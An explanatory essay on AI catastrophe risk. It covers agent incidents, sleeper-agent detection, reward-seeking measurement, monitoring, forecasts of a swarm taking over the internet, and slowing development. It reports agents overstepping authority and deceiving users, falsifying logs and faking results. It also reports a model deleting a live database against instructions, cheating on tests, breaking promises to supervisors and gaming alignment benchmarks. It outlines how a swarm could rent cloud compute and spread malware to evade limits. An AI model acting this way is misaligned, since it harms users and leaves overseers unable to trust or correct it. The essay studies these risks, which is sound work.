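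No known incident has come close to a catastrophe. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, but the fakes the investigators saw were small trials and easy to spot.

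The investigators found that the agents left an enormous trail of evidence and that existing monitors would have caught them, which gives some grounds for optimism. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A more capable group of agents might leave less evidence, and monitors would help only if the company were watching.

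Cheating could become much rarer and still do more harm in total if it also became more severe. Suppose cheating becomes 71% rarer, as it did between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, while use grows by half. Total harm would fall only if average severity grew less than 2.3-fold. A break-in at another company does far more than 2.3 times the damage of a skipped check, so total harm would rise if even a small share of failures became that serious.

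## Would solving sleeper agents make AI safe enough overall?

Solving sleeper agents would probably not make AI safe enough, because many serious failures have no hidden trigger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about what they were doing as they did it, so even a perfect sleeper-agent detector would not have stopped them. Solving sleeper agents could still remove a large part of the risk of catastrophe. The size of the reduction depends on how much of that risk comes from hidden behaviour and whether the same methods work against other failures.

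The hopeful argument runs like this:

1. Hidden behaviour is the hardest kind of failure to deal with, because ordinary tests miss it.
2. A tool that exposes hidden behaviour would also expose failures that are easier to see.
3. Success against sleeper agents would therefore greatly reduce the total risk from AI.

Hidden behaviour is hard to find, but finding a failure doesn't fix it. The online shop already knows that its refund agent sometimes misreads an order total, but it has no way to stop this. Rabanser and colleagues list several well-known incidents that involved no secret trigger. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

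A tool that catches hard cases like sleeper agents won't necessarily catch easier ones. Microsoft's scanner looks only for memorised triggers, so it would find nothing wrong with an agent that overpays customers by mistake. An automated audit is more likely to catch that kind of error as well, because it puts a model through many varied conversations.

### How much risk one fix can remove

The total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from honest errors, misuse, attacks, sleeper agents and other failures. Eliminating one of these risks reduces the total by at most its share, unless the fix also reduces the others.

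In an invented example, AI causes 1,000 serious incidents a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Sleeper agents account for 2% of the incidents but 40% of the chance of catastrophe, perhaps because attackers plant them where they can do the most damage. Eliminating them would reduce the incidents from 1,000 to 980, which few people would notice, but it would also cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.2%.

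The table shows how the benefit depends on how much of the original 2% risk comes from sleeper agents. The last column applies if the remaining risk doubles every year.

| Sleeper agents' share of catastrophe risk | Yearly chance after eliminating them | Chance over 30 years if the yearly chance stays constant | Time until growth brings the yearly chance back to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 44% | 1 month |
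| 40% | 1.2% | 30% | 9 months |
| 80% | 0.4% | 11% | 2.3 years |

Without the fix, the chance over 30 years would be 45%. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and we can't find out by counting past incidents, because none of them was a catastrophe.

The share also depends on what counts as a sleeper agent. It might be small if the term covers only models that someone has deliberately poisoned. It could be much larger if the term covers any model that behaves well under observation and badly otherwise, but the problem could also be much harder to solve.

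Adding up the risks gives only an approximation. An attacker who can no longer plant a backdoor may turn to prompt injection, so eliminating sleeper agents might reduce the total risk by less than their share. Some catastrophes might also require two failures at once, such as a sleeper agent and a monitor that nobody has switched on. Fixing either failure would prevent such a catastrophe, so its risk counts toward both shares, and the shares can add up to more than 100%.

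### A sleeper agent can score well on reliability

Improving reliability would not solve sleeper agents either. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing aims its users don't share.

Suppose a sleeper agent handles refunds correctly unless a customer's message contains a certain phrase, which appears in one request in 100,000. The Princeton team ran 26 τ-bench tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. A test of that size would have about a 0.13% chance of including the phrase, and no chance if only the attacker used it.

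Even a test that included the phrase might not lower the agent's consistency score, because the agent would misbehave on all five runs of that task, and five identical failures count as perfectly consistent. Its accuracy would drop slightly, and the separate check for broken rules might catch the misbehavior. Rabanser and colleagues worry that companies could treat reliability as sufficient for safety, when it is only necessary, and use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

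### Reward seeking as a shared cause

Eliminating one kind of failure could also reduce others that have the same cause. The best-studied candidate for a shared cause is reward seeking, in which a model tries to get a high score from whatever grades it, even against the wishes of users or developers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current models routinely write code that passes only the specific tests they face, train on the test data, or play down problems in their work. Each of these can raise a model's score without the model doing the job, and reward seeking could explain them all.

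Reward seeking is hard to measure because it usually looks like good behaviour. If the grader rewards honest work, a model trying to please the grader and a model trying to help will both do honest work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated these two motives by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy learned the opposite. Both then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated:

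grader gap = how often the first copy used comprehensions − how often the second copy did

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison matters because having just read so much about comprehensions might by itself lead a copy to use them. The researchers put the beliefs in training documents because models can distrust information in a prompt. When a prompt stated the grader's preference, GPT-5.5 treated the statement as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

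The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either group against a fictional EU law. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

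The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

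Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. On short Python tasks, models that the researchers had trained to flatter a particular authority, such as users or the company's leadership, showed the largest gap in favour of that authority. The method also found a gap of 86 points in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, but Redwood had already judged that model's tendency to cheat to be weaker.

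These results don't show how common reward seeking is in the products people use. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied across evaluations. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and o3 probably had far more reinforcement learning. Both results may therefore be right, in which case reward seeking would depend on the amount or type of training and would not be inevitable.

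### How training could favour reward seeking

Researchers have begun to describe mathematically why some behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They hope developers can use it to change the pressure that produces a bad trait, instead of correcting each bad behaviour after it appears.

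The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a similar approach, borrowed from population genetics, and gives a simple formula. A model makes many attempts at each exercise, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts had in common. For each batch of attempts, the push towards a behaviour is:

push = c × π × A

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how far above average those attempts score, and c is a constant that depends on the training method. If two behaviours are equally well rewarded but one appears in 10% of attempts and the other in 0.1%, training reinforces the common one 100 times as strongly. Beam's developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they combined how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning with how much reward it earned.

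The formula helps explain why varied training might produce reward seeking. Suppose training uses 100 kinds of exercise in equal numbers. A trick that works on only one kind can appear in at most 1% of all attempts, whereas working out what the grader rewards may help with every kind. If both have the same advantage, reward seeking can start out 100 times rarer within each exercise than the trick is within its own, and still be reinforced equally overall.

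*Physics of RL*, which studies a simplified mathematical model, reaches the same conclusion. In this model, the rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more varied the exercises have to be before it takes over, but enough variety can always make up for that rarity. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many exercises. This is awkward for developers, because they usually add variety to stop models from relying on narrow tricks.

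### Why planted triggers may be different

A planted trigger probably has a different cause. An attacker inserts it by poisoning the training data, so the remedies are to control that data and scan the finished model. If the trigger never appears during reinforcement learning, no attempt shows the harmful behaviour, so π is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages that behaviour. Fixing every flawed grader could therefore leave the backdoor in place.

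The formula is too simple in one respect, because changing a model's weights can affect behaviour that never came up in training. Teaching models to talk like pirates removed some backdoors even though the trigger was absent from that training. A remedy for reward seeking might also weaken a backdoor by accident, but nobody could rely on it.

Reward seeking could also produce a sleeper agent that no one planted. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward seeker has no clear reason to keep behaving well once it concludes that no one is grading it. Such a model would meet the definition of a sleeper agent, with the absence of a grader as its trigger. Microsoft's scanner would be of little use against it because the scanner relies on poisoned examples.

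Hidden traits can also spread when developers train cheaper models on the outputs of more capable ones, as they often do. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, warns that filtering out visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because an unwanted trait could survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers it. Better control of outside data would not prevent this, because the trait would come from the developer's own model.

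### Could one remedy fix many failures?

If reward seeking causes many failures, treating it should reduce them all. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers can partly prevent this with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that doing it no longer means disobeying instructions. This one change to the prompt can reduce several kinds of misbehaviour, though harmful habits can still carry over.

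Training on good behaviour can also have wide effects. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits like truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios from fields such as health and education. The researchers tested the model on more than 50 alignment benchmarks, and it did better on over 80% of them than a model given the same amount of other training. The gains extended to fields the training had not covered.

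However, a benchmark score can't show whether such training removed the underlying cause. A reward seeker that recognised an alignment test would try to give the rewarded answer, so it could also score well. Training might only teach it which answers graders like. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes deceptive alignment as the extreme case of this problem. A more convincing test would apply the two-copy method before and after training and check whether the grader gap had shrunk.

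Developers could also fix failures one at a time, if each fix took little enough time and computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

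All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could see whether a method was working. No such benchmark exists for a sleeper agent with an unknown trigger. Easy fixes for well-understood failures would therefore make hidden behaviour a larger share of the remaining risk, and solving it more valuable. In the invented example, halving every other risk would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.4%, and sleeper agents would account for 57% of the remaining risk.

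### Do the detection tools carry over?

Some methods from sleeper-agent research seem to be useful beyond sleeper agents, although a probe for a planted backdoor may not catch deception that nobody planted. Anthropic built its probe by subtracting a model's activations on one text from its activations on another. According to Qureshi, Evans's work on persona vectors applies much the same method to examples that show a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, and examples that don't. Researchers can use the result to measure the trait or to make it stronger or weaker.

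Methods built for other failures might also help with sleeper agents. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training a model on documents that change its beliefs could reveal other dispositions it would hide if it suspected a test. A secret loyalty to one company or government would be a natural disposition to look for this way, but researchers have hardly explored such uses.

Developers can also monitor for signs of reward seeking during training. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's activation monitor found that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Reading a model's written reasoning is less dependable. In tests of two o3 versions, the models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% they acted to please it without mentioning it.

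### The danger of false confidence

Critics of a focus on sleeper agents could object that solving such a famous problem would make people careless about other AI risks. Executives, customers and regulators who hear that researchers have solved "hidden AI deception" may not ask whether the solution covers only planted triggers. Developers might then engage in risk compensation, giving their models more access and monitoring them less.

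In the invented example, eliminating sleeper agents cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.2%. If the developer responded by giving its models two-thirds more work in dangerous settings, and the remaining risk rose in proportion, the chance would return to 2%. Google's API traffic grew by more than two-thirds in a year without any such breakthrough.

Supporters can reply that the tools would keep finding other problems. This is a good answer for broad audits, which already look for many kinds of behaviour, but a weaker one for probes and weaker still for trigger scanners. A new model could also behave in ways that none of the tools were built to detect. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the organisation has made testing current models its second priority, because such tests can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo now concentrates on how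 trends in training shape behaviour.

Evan Hubinger, who helped create the original sleeper agents, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025).

The research is worth continuing despite the risk of false confidence, though that risk is a reason to describe any success narrowly. Reliably detecting planted triggers would make a developer safer, as long as it kept its other precautions. Before giving a model more access, the developer would still need evidence about other failures, such as reward seeking, which a trigger detector isn't designed to find.

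## How much time is there before a catastrophe becomes possible?

Estimates of the time left range from a few months to more than 20 years, partly because they are about different events. The shortest estimates are for a swarm of AI agents that could do enormous damage over the internet. The longest are for AI that outperforms good professionals in nearly every desk job, though a catastrophe wouldn't require AI that capable. Very few people have tried to forecast when safety research will be ready.

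### Does a catastrophe need wide adoption?

Much of the case for having plenty of time rests on organisations being slow to adopt new technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability tests, compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published the same month, Cotra and Narayanan debated how far the comparison holds.

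Narayanan argued that an agent whose mistakes are expensive has to learn much of its job inside real organisations, which takes time. A refund agent can't encounter every unusual complaint in a laboratory, and no shop will let it make thousands of costly mistakes for practice. On this view, developers will have had many years of smaller failures to learn from by the time AI does most of the economy's important work.

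Cotra replied that when the first disastrous use of AI happens matters more than when the last cautious profession adopts it. Criminals won't wait for a regulator's approval before using AI. AI companies might also use their models mainly to speed up their own research, so the rest of the world would notice little until very late.

The incidents of 2026 fit Cotra's account better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and those in AISI's incident were taking tests, and Anthropic's models misbehaved during tests and internal use. They could all reach outside targets without having any customers, because the internet was already in use worldwide.

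Some catastrophes, such as a fault in one model that stopped most banks and power companies at once, would still depend on wide adoption. But slow adoption also delays defence. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, points out that a company like Google could strengthen its security against AI attacks, while hospitals, schools and water systems can take years to patch their software. If attackers adopt a new model within weeks, a hospital's caution about new technology leaves it less protected.

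In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admitted to three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one area, such as hacking, while it stayed weak in others.

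The third admission affects the timetable most. In 2025, Narayanan said that if the advantage in cybersecurity shifted from defenders towards attackers, he would be convinced that some level of AI capability was too dangerous to build without new protections. He saw no sign of such a shift then. He and Kapoor now consider one plausible, though not certain, and call for urgent action.

They remain cautiously optimistic about control, which means using restrictions and monitoring to limit what an agent can do even if its aims are bad. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that better ones can keep pace with more capable agents if companies invest enough. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment. It also rejects the claims that AI will spread slowly and that there are strict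 limits on how fast it can progress.

### Will smaller failures give enough warning?

Kapoor and Narayanan's *continuity hypothesis* is that visible, minor failures will come before severe ones, which gives people a chance to respond. They think events in 2026 support it. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce.

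The order of events does fit, because an OpenAI team noticed warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company failed to act in time.

People outside the company waited longer. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI began to explain what had happened only at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse it was than the first announcements implied. If the time horizons of AI agents double every four months, they grow by about 70% during a three-month delay.

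The first minor failure is a useful warning only if people have time to notice the problem and fix it before the first severe one. Suppose that a swarm capable of catastrophic damage could exist 8 to 14 months after the July attack, and that companies and governments need a year to prepare. The warning would come early enough if the swarm took 14 months but too late if it took 8, even though the continuity hypothesis would hold in both cases.

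In 2025, Narayanan gave three reasons for expecting continuity. He thought it was likely by default, and that researchers could help bring it about by measuring the right things. His third reason is grounds for hoping for continuity but isn't evidence of it. He argued that without continuity, policy would be in a very bad place, because people could demand costly precautions against any imaginable danger, such as aliens landing tomorrow.

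Narayanan also said that if no early warning came, the most likely explanation would be poor measurement. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its supporters could blame poor measurement for the lack of warning before a catastrophe. The failures that people notice come disproportionately from agents that are bad at hiding. As agents get better at hiding, a year with few noticed failures will become weaker evidence of safety.

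### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet within a year?

The best-known short estimate comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would count as a catastrophe. The essay appeared in mid-September 2026, so the deadline falls between March and September 2027. Amodei gives no probability for such an attack.

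A botnet is a network of devices that someone controls remotely through malicious software, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controller can, for example, order all the devices to send traffic to one website until the site stops working. A botnet called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and over 600,000 at its peak, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected over three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. Each of these botnets was a tiny part of the internet.

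Amodei's estimate has two main premises. The first is that AI capability is growing faster because AI now helps build the next generation. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it could grow to about 2.8 times its current level in six months and eight times in a year. But nobody knows what task length would let an agent take over the internet, so the trend can't confirm the estimated date.

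The second premise is that misalignment stays about as bad as it was in July. The evidence for this is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 71% less often than its predecessor in Gray Swan's tests, and OpenAI now monitors its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or testing. But an improvement of this size may not be enough when companies run many tests. If AI companies run 100 large tests a year, each with a 1% chance of producing a hostile swarm, the chance of at least one swarm that year is 63%. If the chance per test falls by 71%, the yearly chance is still 25%.

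Several security experts dispute what the July attack showed. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the test's isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the episode negligence. They may well be right about the cause, in which case basic precautions would prevent many similar attacks. But a company could be negligent again, and its agents will be more capable by then.

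A stronger objection is that an AI swarm has to run on expensive chips, whereas the cameras and routers in an ordinary botnet cost its controller almost nothing. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, says in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can cut off a swarm that uses it, and attackers who run a free model have to pay for the chips. John Thickstun of Cornell University thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon because few places in the world could host the most capable models.

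A swarm might find a way around this limit. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the risks of new technologies, suggests that agents could rent computing power from a cloud company that doesn't realise its customer is an AI. The model also wouldn't have to run on every device. A few hundred agents on rented chips could write ordinary malicious software and use it to control millions of cameras. The limit on computing power makes a takeover harder to carry out and easier to interrupt, but doesn't rule it out.

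The experts also disagree about how much damage to expect. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thinks a takeover of the whole internet is nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. In 2024, a single faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

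These two views are compatible. A swarm would not have to control the entire internet to cause a catastrophe, but "many billions" is well short of hundreds of billions. The literal takeover Amodei describes looks unlikely by September 2027. An attack through a few shared suppliers is a more plausible route to damage on that scale, and no one has shown that it will remain infeasible after that date.

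### What are the longer forecasts about?

Most forecasts of AI progress do not mention catastrophe. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a poll on when AI might outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) in 2047.

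Others expect less demanding milestones sooner. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned his view from earlier that year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's fast progress in mathematics. In a debate Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

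A few people forecast the catastrophe itself. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of AISI, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim that the figure is precise. He thinks that what people do over the next 2 to 10 years will decide whether that happens. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

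| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2026 | A misaligned swarm could take over the internet | 6 to 12 months |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | A couple of years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any expert | 20% before 2029 |
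| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |
| Irving | October 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI kills everyone | About 50%, decided within 2 to 10 years |

The first and last dates could both be right, because a catastrophe might require only one or two dangerous skills, while the panel's milestone requires AI to be good at everything. For example, an AI that hacks better than any person but can't run a meeting would fail the institute's test in dozens of occupations, yet it could still bring down a payments network.

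A median also doesn't show how likely the early outcomes in a forecast are. If safety researchers finished their work in 2030, they would be a decade ahead of Erdil's median for full automation, but Erdil estimates a roughly one-in-five chance that an intelligence explosion would come first.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that people who expect advanced AI to be very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. A poll of such leaders will therefore tend to give earlier dates than a poll of a wider group.

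### How good have the forecasters been?

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

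Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters on one panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

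Todd suggests a rough correction to company leaders' forecasts, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. Applying that correction to Amodei's estimate gives a range of 6 to 36 months, or March 2027 to September 2029.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress in *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), though their median dates were later. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, anything the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

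These corrections could mislead, because eighteen months is a short record and forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may not be underestimating AI's effects on the world. Todd notes that most people correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which fits Narayanan's view that adoption is slow. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI did much better on technical questions than on politics or culture. Whether a capable swarm causes a catastrophe depends on laws, company security and public reactions as well as on the technology, so forecasters' stronger record on technical questions covers only part of the problem.

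### When will safety research be ready?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left.

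The four years end in July 2027, within the period that Amodei worries about, and the problem remains unsolved. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra wrote that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage and has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI would try to escape human control. The risk is hard to limit with confidence even over a few months.

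Newer forecasts of when researchers will solve alignment are rare, and the closest one is indirect. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks what share of alignment experts will consider the techniques of 2029 sufficient. The median answer was about 31%, and the middle half of the predictions ran from 16% to 52%. So these forecasters expected most experts to remain unsatisfied in 2029. However, only 33 people had taken part, and the question opened in January 2025, before most of the progress and all of the incidents of 2026.

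The lack of dates is understandable because researchers have no agreed test for whether they have solved alignment, whereas anyone can check whether an AI has solved a mathematics problem. Researchers also disagree about how hard alignment is. Hubinger (evhub) illustrates this with a graph by Anthropic's Chris Olah that shows three very different views.

Some people's recommendations imply a rough estimate. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, is far more pessimistic. It expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, which implies that it doesn't expect alignment to be ready by 2030. MIRI also declines to rule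 out such an AI within a year or two.

These views differ by years, and no one has a track record on this question that could show which is closer. Todd could compare capability forecasts with benchmark results and show that progress was faster than forecast. The closest thing to an alignment forecast that can be checked is OpenAI's 2023 goal, which now looks too optimistic.

### Can AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

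OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI to do the safety work, and many optimists still expect AI to do it. They reason that if AI speeds up all research, safety research will speed up whenever capabilities research does.

AI is doing more research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In 2025, Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if data from inside AI companies showed that they were rapidly handing broad responsibilities to AI. Anthropic's figure is some evidence of this, but it covers only one company and one kind of work.

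If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as ever on the other 74%, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time, or larger, because Claude may also help with the tasks that people lead. The 26% figure does not separate safety research from capability research.

Even if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, safety might still come too late. Suppose that, without help from AI, dangerous AI is four years away and the means of making it safe are six years away. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous AI arrives in two years and the means of making it safe arrive in three. The dangerous period shrinks from two years to one. For safety to arrive first, AI would have to speed up safety research more than 1.5 times as much as capability research.

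Published results suggest that AI is very useful for some kinds of safety research but not yet for others. The automated researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested beat experienced people at reducing well-known alignment failures, but they had benchmarks that immediately showed whether an idea had worked. AI has done worse where success is a matter of judgment, such as when models designed tests for METR and when Anthropic's automated auditor missed two of three saboteurs in its summary.

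Capability research also requires judgment, but developers can often measure its results directly, by whether a model solves more problems or costs less to run. Safety results are harder to measure because, as Cotra notes, a model may simply have learned to game the alignment benchmarks. An automated researcher that worked towards those benchmarks could mistake gaming for real progress thousands of times a day. If it were itself a reward seeker, it might produce findings that convince its reviewers whether or not the findings are true.

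*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that a burst of faster progress might come just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and earlier alignment methods stop working. Safety researchers would then be getting more help from AI than before, but with less reason to trust it.

On the other hand, capability research may run into limits that much of safety research avoids. The presentation lists several, including diminishing returns from new ideas, the time it takes to retrain models from scratch, and the cost of large experiments, though it describes none as decisive. The automated safety researchers, for example, needed only short experiments on a single chip. If results from such small experiments carry over to the largest models, safety research could speed up more than capability research. So far the automated researchers' methods have worked on models a few times larger,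 but the jump to a leading commercial model is much bigger.

The balance also depends on what developers tell their AI systems to work on. A company that gives safety 5% of its automated research could quadruple that work by raising the share to 20%, without waiting for a better model. Its safety research would speed up less than fourfold, because people would still have to choose the questions and check the answers.

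## Can slowing AI development give safety work time to catch up?

Slowing AI development could give safety research time to catch up, but the slowdowns that AI companies have adopted so far are small. One forecasting group estimates that they would delay the most dangerous systems by days or weeks. People who favour slowing down think safety research needs at least another year, and some think many years. A delay that long would have drawbacks, and it would require new laws and perhaps an agreement between the United States and China.

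### How restraint can substitute for faster research

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three abilities that people need in order to develop advanced AI safely:

- Safety progress: the ability to develop more capable AI without losing control of it.
- Risk evaluation: the ability to track and forecast how dangerous the next step would be.
- Capability restraint: the ability to hold back or redirect development when safety requires it.

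Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a simple model to relate safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, and restraint holds the frontier back in the meantime. A developer needs risk evaluation to know where the range ends and therefore when to stop.

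If dangerous AI is two years away and the methods for making it safe are three years away, developers can close the gap by delaying dangerous AI for a year, even if safety research gets no faster. A one-year delay is enough only if safety research continues at full speed. If the slowdown also deprived safety researchers of better AI assistants, and they worked a quarter more slowly as a result, their three years of work would take four, and developers would have to delay dangerous AI for two years.

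For this reason, Carlsmith wants any slowdown to leave room for alignment research, including research done by AI. He also prefers safety checks at each new level of capability to a single long pause after which the race resumes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence first, so that smarter people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it depends on changing human brains.

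### How much time does safety research need?

Amodei expects that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't deceive, cheat or hack well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do all three, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

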